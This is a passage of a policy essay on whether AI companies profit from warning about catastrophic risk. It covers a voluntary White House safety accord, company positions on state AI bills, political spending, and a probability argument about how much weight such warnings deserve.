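- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. These should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
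- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. Each company has to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

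None of the commitments in these accounts covers discrimination, privacy, intimate images or the working conditions of data labellers. A company could include bias when it checks whether a model behaves as intended, but it wouldn't have to. The named risks are nearly the same as those in the companies' own frameworks. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

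The accord creates no legal duties, and nobody announced any penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said, "They're really going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on internet and society at Harvard, objected that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. The computer scientist Robin Jia was also sceptical of trusting the companies so much, citing the recent hacks.

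This is the kind of result Gebru predicted. The companies' years of warnings about one danger led to promises that suited them and covered only that danger. It is much less clear that the warnings are why the promises are voluntary. Trump had long opposed new AI rules, and earlier the same day he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. If Altman and Amodei had said nothing about catastrophe, Trump would still have been very unlikely to sign a law making their companies liable for discrimination. More likely, there would have been no accord at all.

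The warnings could still have an effect later. A company facing a strict state bill can now say that it already has auditors and argue for waiting to see how they do. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had helped make an earlier congressional report on AI legislation obsolete, according to Duball. That would worry anyone who thinks companies exaggerate those advances. But the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn their promises into law over time, and Amodei said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

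### What companies did about state laws

Most AI companies have fought laws meant to prevent catastrophe, which is some evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe benefits them. The three best-known bills came from California and New York.

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. After Newsom vetoed it, California passed the milder SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't create new liability for the damage a model does. New York's RAISE Act became similar to SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes.

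| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act (signed December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it in August 2024, preferring federal rules | Did not endorse it; asked in August 2025 for compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead | Expressed support when Hochul signed it |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes in July 2024; said in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it in September 2025 | Expressed support when Hochul signed it |
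| Google | Opposed it in summer 2024 | Did not endorse it | Its trade groups opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed it in summer 2024 | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Its trade groups opposed the bill |

"Regulatory capture" can refer to two opposite strategies. In one, large companies seek strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and this record is strong evidence against that version. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the most detailed reply to the critics, treats it as the most popular form of their story. But SB 1047 exempted models that were cheap to train, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would have been free of most of the burden. SB 1047 would also have been particularly awkward for Meta, which gave away its models' weights and so couldn't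 shut down other people's copies. OpenAI and Google could have supported the bill to hurt a rival, but they opposed it.

The other strategy is to keep the rules weak for everybody, and Gebru accuses the companies of this. She would explain the puzzle by saying that companies want people to be afraid but don't want the laws that fear might produce. In this account, they talk about a future danger that only they understand, offer to test for it themselves, and resist anyone who would make them pay for damage. That would explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which threatened lawsuits, and later supported the RAISE Act, which mostly requires paperwork.

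That fits OpenAI quite well but Anthropic less well. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to drop most enforcement before any harm occurred and to rely more on holding developers responsible after a catastrophe. This would have weakened the bill, but a company trying to escape liability would hardly have proposed it.

The simplest explanation for this opposition is that companies dislike expensive rules, whatever the rules are about. Colorado's AI Act is a useful comparison because it was about discrimination. The version Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to avoid it. The positions of individual AI developers are harder to determine because trade groups did much of the public arguing. TechNet, one of the most active groups, whose members include Google and Meta, pressed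 for changes and a delay. In 2025 legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

The companies' requests to the federal government also covered both kinds of law. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have blocked both Colorado's act and any successor to SB 1047. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump revived the idea in an executive order that December and singled out Colorado's law, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers. So politicians who want to weaken laws against discrimination have had their own reasons, which don't depend on fear of extinction.

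Campaign money from AI companies and their executives has also gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. OpenAI describes his donations as personal. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own funds, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and opposes Leading the Future.

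The companies that warn most about catastrophe seem to resist binding laws least, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if warnings were mainly a tool for avoiding those laws. Anthropic has warned the most and given the most support to binding rules, while Meta has said little about extinction and spent heavily against state regulation. With only four companies, this evidence is only suggestive. A critic could reply that SB 53 burdened Anthropic very little, since it already published a safety framework, and that $20 million is a cheap way to look responsible before selling shares. That reply would be more convincing if Anthropic had stayed out of the argument over SB 1047, which would have burdened it more.

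### Belief, profit and truth

Much of the exchange in autumn 2026 confused three questions: whether executives believe their warnings, whether the warnings make them money and whether the warnings are true.

Alexander's evidence mainly concerns whether AI leaders believe their warnings. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 strategy conversation in which Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Amodei had no job in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The conversation is very hard to explain as marketing for a product he would start selling a decade later.

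The same history is less flattering to OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy, and Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avert an arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalls, in an account Alexander takes from the New Yorker, that Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" One company can therefore contain someone who sincerely fears the technology and someone who mainly wants to sell it, so there may be no good answer to what "the company" believes.

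Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He is right about the strongest ones, in which companies fake their fear, but his evidence doesn't bear on the weaker claim that companies benefit from a fear they really have. Lennard makes this weaker claim when she says that, whatever the executives think, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in schools was growing. But the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation are a more obvious explanation for the timing.

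If companies do profit from warnings, it is sensible to give less weight to their word. This is different from concluding that the danger is small. Suppose somebody puts the chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous at 5%, and thinks a company that profits from fear would issue warnings with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't. After hearing the warning, that person should raise the 5% only to

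0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 5.6%.

A scientist with nothing to sell might have a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't. That warning would raise a 5% estimate of the danger to about 14%. All these numbers are invented. The company's warning is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the estimate below 5%.

So warnings from people with no AI product to sell matter more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that putting the chance of human extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable". Forbes Australia reported that in November, at the Toronto lectures named after him, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people don't know how to keep it under control. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics,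 in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

None of these people is completely neutral. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that exists to warn about AI, and researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Independent scientists also read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations. But running an AI company doesn't lead everyone to issue warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

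In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people building a technology know best what it will do. He has a point about the journalists. Coxon was a junior researcher of 27, and building a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on pathogens or on how societies collapse. But Ball also describes the danger as a story the industry imposed, which is hard to reconcile with his own examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking were giving these warnings years before ChatGPT, and neither was selling an AI product.

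People can distrust AI companies and still accept that AI is dangerous. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* accepts that AI risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is among them, and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the human future. On that view, a true warning weakens the company's position, because an executive who honestly believes the product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone has given lawmakers an excellent reason not to let the company police itself.
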